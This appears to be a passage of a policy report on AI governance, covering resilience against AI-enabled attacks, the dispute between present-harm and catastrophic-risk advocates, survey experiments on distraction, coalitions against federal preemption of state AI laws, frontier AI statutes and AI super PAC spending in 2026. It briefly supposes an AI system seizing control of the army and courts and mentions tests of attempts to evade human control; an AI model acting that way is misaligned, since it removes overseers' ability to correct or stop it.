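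The claim that resilience is neglected is a judgement, because it isn't based on a comparison of spending on resilience with spending on other safeguards. Recent events give it some support. Whittaker notes that reports of PHP bugs are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. The NCSC, in *Cyber chief*, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Climate policy is a rough comparison. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but nobody has published an equivalent figure for AI.

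Slow decision-making in institutions can also help attackers. A hospital may take years to adopt AI in its wards, which limits how fast AI can disrupt medicine. But the same hospital may take weeks to install a security fix, and a criminal with an AI agent can act without waiting for anyone's approval.

Some harms would leave little time for repair, or nobody able to carry it out. An unchecked outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about a millionfold in 100 days, so even meeting CEPI's target would be too late for many people. If an AI system or a small group had taken control of the army and the courts, government agencies could no longer remove it. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that some damage could be permanent. Harm to an election usually leaves more time for repair, as long as the losers obey the courts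 and the next election is real.

For the largest harms, the most valuable resilience measures are those that act before or during an attack, such as DNA screening, secure networks and early detection of outbreaks. Restrictions on models can also give defenders time to build these measures. PHP's defenders needed months of secrecy to protect the biggest hosts. If a widely available model had let every attacker find the same flaws in the first week, most servers would have had no fix to install.

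## Does campaigning on both risks together help or hurt?

Most of these safeguards need political support, but their most likely supporters have argued for a decade about which AI dangers deserve attention. Groups worried about elections and groups worried about catastrophe have still worked well together to stop laws they both opposed. But they have mostly pursued new rules separately, partly because rules about political speech attract opponents and lawsuits that rules about weapons do not.

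### Who accuses whom of distraction

People who put present harms first argue that talk of superintelligence and extinction draws attention away from damage AI is already doing. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called such talk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This criticism became more common after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards a *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year.

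Some of these critics also question the companies' motives. An essay in Undark argues that executives give up far less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by addressing the harms and costs of their current products. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for worrying about future suffering while ignoring actual suffering in poorer ones, and points to misinformation in Kenya that predates chatbots. It also describes the more moderate position of Britain's House of Lords, which called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and listed disinformation among the near-term dangers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

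People who put catastrophe first rarely deny that present harms are real, but they argue that catastrophic harms would be much larger. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who think the dangers of advanced AI are far greater than any near-term concern. On this view, when a legislature spends a month on campaign advertisements, it has less time for a danger that could kill millions. Others who put catastrophe first see little conflict between the two concerns. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger from AI usually goes along with concern about others.

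Election manipulation involves both kinds of risk. Campaigners against present harms usually include it, and it could also help someone take power permanently. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Bales does, that political damage from today's systems could make other existential risks worse, but it does not estimate how likely this is. Experts' concerns also span both kinds of risk. Saeri and colleagues found that the same share of their experts, 21.6%, put "loss of consensus reality" (a breakdown in people's shared sense of what is true) among their top three concerns as put dangerous AI capabilities there.

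### Three proposals for cooperation

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that people working on near-term AI problems and people working on long-term ones have practical reasons to use each other's work. Policies and working relationships built around today's problems could shape how governments handle more powerful systems. People working on near-term problems could also benefit from the forecasts and contingency plans of those working on long-term ones.

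Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the conflict. The labels mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. A faked phone call before a primary and a government that uses chatbots to stay in power for decades might involve the same model, but they differ on the other three questions. The labels can also lead people to attack positions that their opponents don't hold. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. Their actual disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and useful now.

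Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the two sides can support the same measure for different reasons, without settling such disagreements. They borrow this idea, called an "incompletely theorized agreement", from constitutional law. It is useful when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. For instance, governments that disagreed about where rights come from still supported the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas name measures against AI-enabled disinformation as a natural candidate, because a society that can't tell what is true will handle other dangers badly.

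The historical cases in Stix and Maas's paper offer some encouragement for campaigning together. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, won over officials and helped prepare the way for a 1972 arms control treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas argue, missed a chance to influence policy. But a few chosen cases can't show that unity made the difference.

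Stix and Maas also point out several weaknesses. An agreement can collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy, or be so vague that it commits nobody to anything. Almost everyone would sign a statement that "developers should act responsibly," but a proposal for a certification scheme with named tests would show whether the groups really agree.

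### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across groups.

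As intended, the catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| How people rated present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
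| AI is capable of causing them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI is capable of causing them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12, not significant |
| They are likely within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant |
| They are likely within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact would be large | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline |
| Their impact would be large | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11, not significant |

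The labels account for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 predictions, and about three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. Only the drop of 0.42 supports the distraction claim, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. That experiment's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

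This is good evidence about how people react to a few headlines, but the experiments didn't test years of repeated coverage. In the first two experiments, each person rated only one statement about present harms, chosen at random from a set that covered bias and job losses as well as misinformation, so the results provide little evidence about elections in particular. The main results also rely on ratings, which let a person rate every danger highly, while a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which projects to fund.

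### Money, news and legislators' time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, this talk raises investment in AI, and the investment draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. The paper takes the charge against company leaders more seriously, because executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could delay rules on present harms.

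*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the Hoes and Gilardi result is evidence against the simple claim that individuals get distracted, but leaves open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

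Whether one topic displaces another depends on whether total attention can grow. Consider a hypothetical legislature that holds ten hearings a year on AI, nine of them about present harms. Catastrophic risk then grows to take up 40% of the hearings. If the total stays at ten, hearings on present harms fall from nine to six. If the new interest raises the total to 30, they rise to 18, even though their share drops from 90% to 60%. Critics who look at the share and supporters who look at the number of hearings could therefore both be right.

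President Biden's executive order of October 2023 expanded AI policy to address both catastrophic risk and more immediate harms, so officials did not have to choose between them. It told developers to report on very large training runs, asked for guidance on labelling AI-made content and addressed discrimination by algorithms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress has done much less, but not because work on one risk left no time for the other. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. A federal bill on deceptive AI in elections had been stuck in committee since 2025. Household costs seem to have drawn more of legislators' attention than either elections or catastrophic risk.

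The evidence on news and grants is thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarmist stories often took up existential themes, but we can't tell from it which stories editors would have run instead. Work on the two risks is most likely to compete for specialist staff, since an engineer who spends a week writing a pathogen test can't spend that week on an election test.

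### The alliance against a ban on state laws

In May 2025 a US House committee approved a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. More than 100 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter asking Congress to reject the ban. The signers included the Brennan Center, Public Citizen and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which all work on elections. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaign for rules on the most dangerous models, also signed. So did the Distributed AI Research Institute, although its research director, Hanna, was one of the best-known critics of warnings about AI catastrophe. The signers expected to disagree about other parts of the bill but wrote that they were "united" against the ban.

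The letter mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons but left out elections, so the election groups raised them in their own statements. The Brennan Center warned that the ban would leave elections vulnerable, and Public Citizen listed election integrity among the state efforts the ban threatened. After the vote, Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, mentioned laws that protect candidates from deepfakes. MacKenzie's statement for ARI, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, emphasised children's safety, artists and consumers rather than ARI's own special concern.

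The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, so this was a serious defeat for the industry. But the election and catastrophe groups don't deserve most of the credit. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, most Republican governors had signed a letter against the ban. The Center for American Progress reports that the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise she had negotiated because she feared technology companies would keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

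The alliance was close to what Stix and Maas had proposed, but easier to form. Everyone who wanted any state AI law had a reason to oppose the ban, and they didn't have to agree on what a good law would contain. The groups have since had to repeat the effort. That November, when Congress considered adding a ban to a defence bill, more than 250 organisations signed Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed blocking state laws for three years. Common Cause, which works on voting rights, signed a letter described in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

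The 2026 proposal also showed how the alliance could split. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress could answer that objection by adding strict federal rules for the most capable models. If Congress still blocked state laws, some catastrophe groups might accept the deal, while election groups might lose the deepfake laws they had won in dozens of states. The groups have never had to agree in advance on what each would give up.

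### Frontier laws that leave out elections

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. None of the laws' main supporters works primarily on elections.

| Law | Main supporters | What lawmakers dropped or left out |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and an economic justice group sponsored it; Anthropic endorsed it | The ability to shut a model down, required in a bill vetoed in 2024; outside audits |
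| New York, 2025 | The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Illinois, 2026 | The Secure AI Project helped shape it; OpenAI and Anthropic backed it | An outside judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the laws from the other two campaigns. Copying a definition makes a law easier to pass and to obey, but each state that copies this one also leaves out election harm.

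The Illinois bill's narrow subject probably helped it pass. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The main industry objection came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, which said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic could accept annual audits of their own safety plans, but they might not have supported a bill that also regulated what their models can write about candidates.

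Legislators in these states have dealt with elections in bills separate from their frontier laws. IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* lists three California laws against election deepfakes, all signed in 2024, a year before the state's frontier law. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier law, introduced a separate bill to require provenance data on AI-made content.

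### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Bores then became the main target in the most expensive fight over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, took opposite sides. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

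In June's Democratic primary for a New York City seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the cause. In November, Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million, their most on any competitive race, on a Republican Senate candidate who lost. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Voters who were angry about AI were thinking about electricity and local land use at least as much as weapons or deepfakes.

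Election manipulation was not a stated priority for either network, and the fight showed that former allies disagreed over methods. Public Citizen had signed the 2025 letter alongside ARI, whose president, Brad Carson, later co-founded Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Public Citizen's criticism of "corporate supremacist" super PACs, which build up large funds to punish candidates who oppose an industry's preferred rules. A safety group may see Anthropic's money as the only way to match the spending of OpenAI's investors, while a group that works to keep corporate money out of elections may see it as part of the problem.

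Public First's supporters can point out that Anthropic barred an associated nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network. A joint campaign could avoid much of the conflict by refusing money from AI companies, but it would have far less to spend than its opponents.

### The case for separate campaigns

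People can oppose a rule about political content for reasons unrelated to AI. Politicians who expect the rule to hurt their side will fight it, and anyone whose speech it restricts can sue. A federal judge has already struck down two of California's election deepfake laws. Those rulings did not affect the state's frontier AI law because it contains no rules on political speech.

If one law had contained both kinds of rule, a court that struck down one might still have kept the other, because American courts often remove an unconstitutional provision and keep the rest. A veto is the greater risk, because a governor usually has to sign or reject a whole bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier AI bill has a 60% chance of becoming law alone, an election bill 30%, and a combined bill 40%. Combining them helps the group campaigning on elections but hurts the group campaigning on catastrophic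 risk. Both gain only if joint lobbying raises the combined bill's chances above 60%.

Public agencies can face the same problem. In 2025 CISA cut back its work on election disinformation, which had angered many Republicans, and also reduced its support for sharing warnings about cyberattacks. The political fight over disinformation may have made the cybersecurity work harder to defend, though the two cuts could have had separate causes.

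In February 2025, Britain's government openly narrowed the remit of its AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change and that a sharper focus would protect people from those who might use AI against democratic institutions.

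Supporters of separate campaigns can see this as a sensible retreat from disputes that might have lost a scientific body its political support. But ministers did not give that as their reason, and people who work on bias lost a possible ally. The institute still did work relevant to elections after the change. Its researchers helped produce the large persuasion study that Hackenburg and colleagues published later that year, which measured how far chatbots move opinions and didn't require anyone to decide which opinions are acceptable.

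### Rules about process

That distinction suggests how the two groups could write some rules together. A law can require a company to run tests, keep records, report incidents and hire an auditor without telling anyone what they may say about a candidate. Illinois already uses this approach for catastrophic risk. Auditors there check whether a company has followed its own published safety commitments, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An auditor could also check whether a company ran the persuasion tests it promised, without taking a side on immigration or taxes.

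A company can pass an audit with a poor safety plan, as long as it follows the plan. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Dougherty that an Illinois auditor might confirm that a company took every step it promised, and the model could still be risky to release. Audits protect elections even less, because unless legislators require safety plans to cover manipulation, a company can leave it out and still pass.

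Process rules can also violate free speech if they force companies to describe political content. A California law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as disinformation and foreign political interference. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and California later agreed not to enforce it.

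A joint proposal would be safer if companies were asked for facts that don't depend on a definition of disinformation. They could report how far each major model moved opinions in a standard test, how many networks of fake accounts they banned, and how long each network had operated. The same report could include results on weapons and on attempts to evade human control. Election groups and groups focused on catastrophic risk wouldn't have to agree on which danger matters more. Election groups would get figures that companies now publish only voluntarily, and the other groups would gain allies in defending the audit system.
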